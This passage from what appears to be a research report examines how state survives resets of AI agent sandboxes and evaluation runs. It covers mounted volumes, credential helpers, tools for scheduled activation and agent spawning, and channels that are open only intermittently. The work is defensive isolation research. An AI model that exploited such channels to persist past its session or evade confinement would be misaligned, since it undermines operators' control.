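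Reversing the order can also confirm the direction of an effect, as it did in the replay experiment. But the order test misses leftover state that doesn't change a result, such as a readable password that no agent used. A marker in the credential helper would reveal that state.

### What software testers had already found

Automated software tests have the same problem. A test suite often runs thousands of small tests in one process, and one test can change a value that a later one reads. In *Empirically Revisiting the Test Independence Assumption*, Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 96 tests from five bug-tracking systems whose results depended on the order in which the tests ran. Running the tests in their usual order revealed none of these dependencies. In 94 cases, changing the order caused a test to fail when it should have passed. In the other two, the usual order hid a real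 fault in the program for three years.

Developers often left the dependence in place. They changed code for 38 of the 96 tests, but in 28 of those cases they only specified the order in which the tests had to run. They added a comment for another 49. An evaluator who always runs benchmark tasks in the same order may likewise get stable scores while the dependence remains.

Later work named the roles tests play. *On the Use of Mutation in Injecting Test Order-Dependency* (2021) defines a polluter as a test that alters shared state, a victim as one that fails because of the change, and a cleaner as one that repairs the state when run between them. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) adds the brittle test, which passes only after another test has prepared the state. An agent that succeeds only because it finds an earlier run's results is like a brittle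 test.

Cleaners explain why one reversal is not enough. If the order is polluter, cleaner, victim, the victim passes. In reverse, the victim runs first and passes again. It fails only if it runs after the polluter without the cleaner in between, and neither order includes that sequence. Zhang and colleagues compared several search methods on 4,176 human-written tests from four programs:

| Method | Dependent tests found |
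|---|---|
| One reversed order | 21 |
| 10 random orders | 21 |
| 100 random orders | 24 |
| 1,000 random orders | 29 |
| Each test alone | 23 |

Four of the tests that only the longest search found depended on three tests running in a particular order. The true total could be higher than 29. *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) reports that the chance of hitting a failing order can be as low as 1.2% in some projects. By the formula above, 59 random orders would miss such a failure about 49% of the time, and an evaluator would need 249 orders for a 95% chance of finding it.

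Zhang and colleagues also narrowed the search by recording which shared variables and files each test read and wrote, then skipping sequences in which no test read anything an earlier one had written. This made the search of pairs about ten times faster. The method uses the overlap between W and R described in the first section, and evaluators could apply it by logging the files each agent run opens. It missed one dependent test because the software didn't track some of the variables, much as a marker-file test misses an unlisted folder.

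The causes are likely to differ for agents. At least 61% of the 96 tests depended on variables in the memory of a shared process, 10% on a database and 4% on files. Agent runs usually start new processes, so those variables don't carry over, but state can still persist in files and services. *Web Test Dependency Detection* (2019) is closer to the agent case because its tests share a web application's stored data. In its example, one test adds a user and a later test searches for that user.

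A bigger obstacle is that an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next in identical environments. Zhang and colleagues could prove a dependence from a single changed result because they excluded tests whose results vary from one execution to the next. Evaluators of agents need many runs in each order. If they only want to test the reset, they can replace the agent with a fixed list of commands.

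Complete isolation, however, is more practical for agents than for test suites. Running each test in its own new process made the suites 10 to 138 times slower, because starting the process took much longer than the test itself. An agent run can last for hours, so taking a few minutes to create a new container and an empty cache adds little to the total time.

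## Why these paths are missed when sandboxes are configured

Operators often keep storage between sessions, sometimes without knowing it, even where a new environment would be easy to create. Six explanations are plausible. Operators may add a path on purpose and forget it, assume a "reset" clears more than it does, fail to find every place where a program keeps its state, or see no error when they miss one. Different people may manage the image, the host and the software that starts the sandboxes. A full reset may take too long. Alternatively, operators may often know about these paths and accept them because they are useful.

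No published study appears to measure how often operators overlook a persistence path. The available evidence is indirect and comes from a forum thread, system designs, security standards and surveys of other configuration errors.

### Paths added for convenience

People add persistence paths on purpose. In *Authenticated Gemini Code Assist in Devcontainer*, a post on Google's developer forum, Koen asked how to stay signed in to Google's coding assistant when a development container is rebuilt. Koen used several containers that received regular updates and had to sign in again after each rebuild. To prevent this, Koen had already mounted two settings folders from the home directory. Anthropic and Docker document similar arrangements for their own products.

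Such a mount can preserve much more than its owner wanted. Someone replying to Koen explained that the assistant keeps its sign-in details in Visual Studio Code's extension storage, and suggested mounting the editor's whole server data folder, `~/.vscode-server`, as a volume. Other extensions use that folder too, so their data would also survive each rebuild.

The thread doesn't show anyone forgetting a mount, and forgetting is hard to document because people don't write about mounts they no longer remember. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of system. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, listed what each part of a self-written trading program was allowed to do, then used a checker to compare the list with the code. This showed that the monitoring component bought shares in a simulated account without waiting for approval. Takashita had designed it that way,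 but the documentation people would rely on said that the AI never bought anything unapproved.

The checker also won't run if the code writes to a destination missing from its list. A similar rule would suit mounts. An operator could have the launch script stop whenever a sandbox has a mount that isn't listed with its purpose. In Takashita's test, the checker caught all eight forbidden actions planted in the code, while an older search for forbidden words caught two. But the checker still missed things in a second program, where it first found three functions with access to a sensitive operation, then eleven after Takashita fixed two blind spots.

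### State in several places

Koen's thread is better evidence that state is scattered. One of the two mounted folders, `~/.config/gcloud/`, kept Google's command-line tool signed in. The coding assistant comes from the same company and ran in the same container, but it stored its sign-in elsewhere. According to the reply, the editor's folder has a different name in the preview edition, and the sign-in is tied to the container's user account.

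Koen could tell that a folder was still missing from the configuration because the login prompt came back after every rebuild. An operator who wants to delete a sign-in, but deletes two folders and overlooks the third, sees no such prompt. The assistant stays signed in, and most people would not take that for a fault.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) suggests that scattered credentials are common. In a manual review of agent project repositories, the researchers found that the configuration in 155 of them (98.7%) risked exposing provider keys, sign-in stores, browser profiles or tool settings to the agent's tools or to programs those tools start. Only 99 of the 155 had measures to manage secrets or remove them from output. The study counts possible exposure, not actual leaks, and does not examine whether anything passes between sessions.

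The difficulty of listing every place is much older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to its owner. Lampson set out what this requires:

1. The program must be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing within itself from one call to the next.
2. It must not call any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, so a weaker rule allows calls to programs that the customer trusts or that are confined in the same way.
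3. Someone must list every channel through which information could leave, and block each one.

Lampson sorted the channels into three groups: storage, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and covert channels such as the program's effect on the computer's speed. Leftover state is in the storage group, where one program writes something that another reads, possibly much later. Lampson thought known storage channels were fairly easy to block and that the main difficulty was identifying all the kinds of storage. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

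A list of mounts isn't enough, because an agent's requests can also reach programs on the host. Each of those programs must be confined, or the operator must be able to trust it to keep nothing. A credential helper isn't confined, and it can't be trusted to keep nothing because its purpose is to store passwords.

In Lampson's problem, a program leaks data to an owner who is waiting for it, but state can be left behind without anyone intending it. Lampson also thought memorylessness was easy to enforce, and gave the example of a procedure without lasting variables. It is harder to enforce for agents, because they do most of their work by changing files.

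### The cost of a full reset

Some operators leave state in place because removing it takes too long. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train agents to use apps on cloud-hosted Android phones. A full reset, such as reinstalling the system image, takes several minutes, which they judged infeasible at their scale. After each task attempt, the software only returns the phone to its home screen, so files and clipboard contents can reach the next attempt. In their first experiments, they also fully reset the phones occasionally, because accumulated state could otherwise make a limited set of tasks trivial.

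A simple formula shows why an operator might compromise in this way. If a full reset takes r minutes, an attempt takes e minutes and the operator resets after every k attempts, then resets take up this share of each phone's time:

r / (r + ke)

The table uses invented values, a four-minute reset and three-minute attempts.

| Attempts between full resets | Time spent on resets | Earlier attempts whose state the last one can inherit |
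|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 0 |
| 5 | 21% | 4 |
| 20 | 6% | 19 |
| 100 | 1% | 99 |

Adding phones doesn't change these shares, because every phone needs its own resets, but longer attempts reduce them. If each attempt lasted three hours, a full reset after every one would take up 2% of the time. Reset time is therefore a good explanation for skipping full resets when training on short tasks, but a poor one for skipping them in long agent sessions.

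Beechey and colleagues also have the agent do some of the cleanup. A task can have three phases: the agent creates the starting conditions, does the task, and then restores a neutral state, for example by deleting a file it created. The software moves on only when the agent has completed the current phase. This can remove the state the task's designers anticipated, but an app may have saved other files that neither they nor the agent knows about.

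Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Sandbox*, reduce the cost by resetting only the state that tasks can change. Several environments share one running copy of an application, such as the server of a web shop, and each has its own private data. A reset works as follows:

1. Before any task runs, the developers write a "resource contract" that lists the databases, user files, browser profiles and other changeable state that a family of tasks needs.
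2. During a task, the system keeps the environment's changes to these resources in private storage.
3. At the reset, it stops accepting requests for that environment and waits for unfinished work.
4. It prepares clean private storage from the unchanged original and switches to it in a single step. The application's processes keep running throughout.

Resets were 1.03 to 7.29 times as fast as in the conventional environments, depending on the application. The waiting in step 3 and the single switch in step 4 proved necessary, since old and new state mixed in all 100 stress tests without them and in none with them.

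The contract serves as D, the reset scope, for everything the environments share. If the developers omit something that a shared process can change, the reset may not restore it. Yan and colleagues say their approach depends on complete contracts, and they add two safeguards: private storage catches file changes even if the contract doesn't list them individually, and a component stays private unless the developers can establish that sharing it is safe. Agents succeeded more often with this approach than in Docker in all twelve comparisons of models and benchmarks. But that doesn't show that the environments were separate, because leftover state can raise a score as well as lower it.

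An ablation provides a rare measurement of how much longer a reset takes when it covers more state. On one web task, a reset took 1.9 seconds when the system managed only the database and 3.0 seconds when it also managed the other state. The paper's reinforcement-learning run used 1,600 training instances with eight attempts each, in batches of 128. If all the environments in a batch reset at the same time, the extra 1.1 seconds would add less than two minutes to the whole run, so saving time would be a poor reason to leave out the other state there. The task only read data, so the ablation measures the added time but not how well the wider reset isolates environments.

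Cost explains why people choose a smaller reset, but not why they wouldn't know what it leaves behind. Beechey and colleagues knew what their reset left behind and described it in their paper.

### One word for several operations

People used to containers might expect a reset to restart every process, but in CUA-Sandbox it does not, by design. Takashita's paper uses "reset" for another operation, a "context reset", which discards the model's working context.

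Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool available to it in one session and classify what each could do. The agent listed 143 tools and sorted their effects into ten classes. Takashita then counted the tools whose effects would survive a context reset.

| Most lasting effect of the tool | Tools | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, using the network, starting a process | 72 | leaves no state |
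| Writing a file in the sandbox | 5 | lasts within the session |
| Sending a message | 10 | survives |
| Committing to a repository, publishing, changing an external service | 46 | survives |
| Scheduling a future activation | 4 | survives |
| Starting another agent | 6 | survives |

The last four rows add up to 66 tools, or 46%. Takashita concludes that cutting off the network would leave all these effects available, because none of them is in the network class. That follows if the operator removes only the tools labelled as network tools. But sending a message or changing an external service still needs a connection, which may run through the harness instead of the sandbox.

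The second row applies only if files written in the sandbox disappear when the session ends. They persist if the folder is a bind mount or a named volume, as the project folder often is. The five file tools must then be added, and the count becomes 71 of 143. Files also persist if the operator resets only the context.

People can also wrongly expect a commit to survive a reset. A commit in a private copy of the repository disappears with the sandbox unless someone fetches or pushes it.

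Whether an effect lasts depends on where the tool writes, which the tool's description usually doesn't include. The agent in this inventory worked only from descriptions. Takashita acknowledges that the inventory covered one session in one environment, that the agent did the classifying, and that nobody observed a reset, so the figure of 66 can't be generalized to other agents. The treatment of files is more informative because it shows how easily someone can assume that anything in the sandbox is gone after the session, even in a paper about what survives.

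There is no comparable evidence that operators choose the wrong reset because of its name. They could make this mistake with AlphaDiana, whose basic reset operation does nothing until a developer implements it, but nobody has reported doing so.

### Paths that are open only some of the time

An operator can inspect a sandbox carefully and still miss a path that isn't in use at the time. Takashita describes this with two counts. The instantaneous cut is the number of connections that cross a boundary at one moment. The temporal cut is the number of different connections that cross it over a period.

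The paper's smallest example has four nodes, numbered 0 to 3, with a boundary separating nodes 0 and 1 from nodes 2 and 3. In a fixed ring, each node is always connected to the next, and node 3 is connected to node 0. Connections 1–2 and 3–0 cross the boundary. In the alternating version, connections 0–1 and 2–3 are open at even steps, and 0–2 and 1–3 are open at odd steps.

| Network | Crossing at an even step | Crossing at an odd step | Crossing over both steps |
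|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Alternating | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who inspects the alternating network at an even step sees nothing crossing the boundary, so they block nothing. But a message can still go from node 0 to node 1 at that step and then to node 3 at the next, odd step.

A volume connects two sessions that never run at the same time, so an operator who looks for a live connection between them won't find one. Takashita notes that an idle agent also has no connection to cut, but its next activation can read what it stored.

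Watching for longer helps only in proportion to the time spent. If a path opens once in every T steps and someone watches w steps in a row from a random starting point, the chance of seeing it open is

min(1, w/T)

Suppose a scheduled job restores a shared cache once a week. An operator who watches for one day has a 14% chance of seeing the job run, and one who watches for three days has a 43% chance. Reading the job's configuration would reveal the path on any day, but only if the operator knows the job exists.

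### Nothing fails

A program usually stops if a required folder is missing, but it rarely reports an error when there is an extra one. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) gives examples of unplanned inputs that can change an evaluation without causing an error. In one case, Microsoft was testing whether agents would choose Azure, its cloud service, when the task didn't name a provider. The tests ran under an account called "azureuser", so the word "azure" appeared in every file path the agent saw. The agent chose Azure, and the testers couldn't tell whether it would have done so anyway.

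In another comparison, one model given the same prompt wrote its program in Python on Linux and in .NET on Windows. Agents also left out login checks when the project folder was named something like "poc", for proof of concept. In all these cases the agent finished its work and the evaluation produced a score.

None of Microsoft's examples involves files from an earlier run, so they support the explanation only by analogy, but the analogy is close because an agent that finds an old settings file has no reason to report it as a fault. Microsoft advises evaluators to publish a manifest with each result, listing the operating system, the configuration of the editor's code checker, and the versions of the tools, model and harness. Two runs could have identical manifests even if one started with an empty package cache and the other inherited a full one. A list of mounts and the result of a marker-file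 test would help show the difference.

Lampson had noticed the same asymmetry. A customer who gets wrong results from a program has evidence of a fault, but a leak of private data generally leaves no sign.

Even when software produces an error, the error may not reach anyone who can act on it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 incidents in one agent system in regular use and counts at least 28 occasions when an error signal existed but never reached a person in a usable form. New cases kept appearing at about the same rate while the developers added defences. A missed persistence path is even harder to notice, because it may produce no error signal.

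A deliberate check can find paths that go unnoticed in ordinary operation. *FDE-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents configure software for deployment. Its developers audited their sandboxes and found that an early configuration gave the agents' processes access to the grader's Docker socket, a special file through which programs control Docker. A process with that access may be able to reach containers and volumes outside its own sandbox. The developers replaced the configuration and now test the isolation on running systems.

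This explanation fits the reported cases better than the other five. The Cursor user and Cramer's team, for example, found leftover state only after it had caused a different problem.

### Several owners

These paths can be missed partly because different people supply different parts of a sandbox. The image may come from a public registry, the host folders from an administrator, and the harness from a research team, so people can check their own part and find nothing wrong. In the GAIA case, auditors passed the benchmark because its tasks do not modify the environment, but a harness written by another team could leave files on the operator's desktop. Divided responsibility can't be the whole explanation, though, because the team behind that harness controlled both the program that launched the runs and the machine they ran on, and still had to correct the path later.

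Research on configuration errors is similarly divided. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) scans widely used images. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examines the settings, tool declarations and skills of coding agents. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) sorts questions developers posted on Stack Overflow. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares the engines that isolate an agent's code.

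| Material | Main finding | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Docker images | 98.0% had at least one flagged misconfiguration | host folders and named volumes attached at start-up |
| 2,660 coding-agent setups | 15.4% had an unpinned tool package or broad advance approval to run commands | state left between sessions |
| 2,613 posts about Kubernetes | 15.4% concerned file-system configuration | errors that nobody noticed |
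| Five sandbox engines | differences in attack surface, leakage and security updates | default settings of finished products |

The image study also flagged embedded secrets in 76.9% of images. Such raw counts can be far too high. According to the paper, Docker found 99.3% of its own raw detections invalid after filtering. Even an accurate image scan would miss most of the paths in this report, because the operator attaches host folders and named volumes when starting the container.

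The 15.4% from the Kubernetes posts can't be used to estimate how often people overlook a persistence path. Developers normally ask for help when something doesn't work, but a persistence path often makes things work better, for instance by saving a login. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026), which reviews studies of multi-container systems, similarly concludes that a successful start is not a sufficient test of a configuration, because it can still be insecure.

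An audit of complete products with their default settings is still missing. *AI Code Sandboxes* lists this audit and an examination of what is present inside each sandbox as planned topics, but its first part covers neither.

Security standards that address leftover information fit agents poorly. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Its control SC-4 is meant to prevent "unauthorized and unintended information transfer via shared system resources", so that information produced by earlier users or roles isn't available to later ones who receive the same resource. The control does not cover components with only one user or role. Agent sessions often run one after another under the same account, so an administrator could reasonably conclude that SC-4 doesn't apply to them. Giving each session its own role would remove that doubt. Information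 transfer through a shared volume that somebody approved is also not obviously "unauthorized".

NIST groups its controls into baselines, which are standard sets for systems whose failure would do little, moderate or serious harm. According to CSF Tools' *SC-4*, only the moderate and high baselines include this control.

Another control, SI-14, is closer to an agent's reset. As reproduced in SPARTA's *SI-14*, it requires the organisation to use components that start in a known state and end after each session or at regular intervals. The organisation fills in a blank to name those components, so whoever completes it has the hard task of listing the places where state can survive. An operator could write "agent containers" in the blank, delete every container on schedule and keep all the volumes.

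NIST's SI-14 control also serves a different purpose from keeping evaluation runs independent of one another. NIST's explanation, quoted by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, is that short-lived components give attackers too little time to exploit a weakness. According to UpGuard's *SI-14*, no NIST baseline includes the control, so an organisation that only follows a baseline won't come across it.

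### Known and accepted

Some of these paths were left open deliberately. Beechey and colleagues regard leftover state as useful "noise" for training. They expect agents trained with it to cope better in ordinary use, because a real phone contains old files and the operator can't undo a social media post by resetting the phone. Koen wanted more state to survive resets. Takashita observes that an agent does its work through the same effects that outlast a reset. An agent that can't commit code, send messages or change an external service leaves nothing behind there, but is of little use for most jobs.

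This reading probably explains many mounts in everyday development, where people want to keep their files and logins. It is less convincing for evaluations. Published designs come disproportionately from people who understand their systems well enough to describe what survives. Several teams also closed a path as soon as they learned of it or saw the harm it could do. The *FDE-Bench* developers replaced their configuration, Razzhigaev and colleagues gave each run isolated folders, and Cline stopped using shared caches in its release jobs. They would have had less reason to make these changes if they had already weighed the risks and accepted them.

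People may also knowingly keep some state without realizing what else they are keeping. For example, someone who mounts an editor's data folder to preserve one sign-in may not know what else the folder contains. In other cases, only some of the people affected know about the state. An engineer may add a shared cache to save ten minutes per run and know exactly what it does, while the researcher who later compares the scores doesn't know it exists.

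A fairly simple study could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would ask operators to list every place where state survives their reset and mark the ones they want to keep. They would then run a marker-file test on the same systems and compare the results with the lists.

| Operator's list | Marker survives | Marker disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Listed and wanted | accepted path | reset deletes too much |
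| Listed and unwanted | tolerated path, perhaps because of cost | operator expected a leak that didn't occur |
| Not listed | overlooked path | reset works as expected |

If 30 of 100 randomly chosen operators had an overlooked path, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 22% to 40%. That is wide, but far more precise than anything available now. The researchers could also find out who added each overlooked path and when. A mount the operator added a year earlier would suggest that the operator forgot it, one added by a colleague would suggest divided responsibility, and one that came with the product would suggest an unexamined default.
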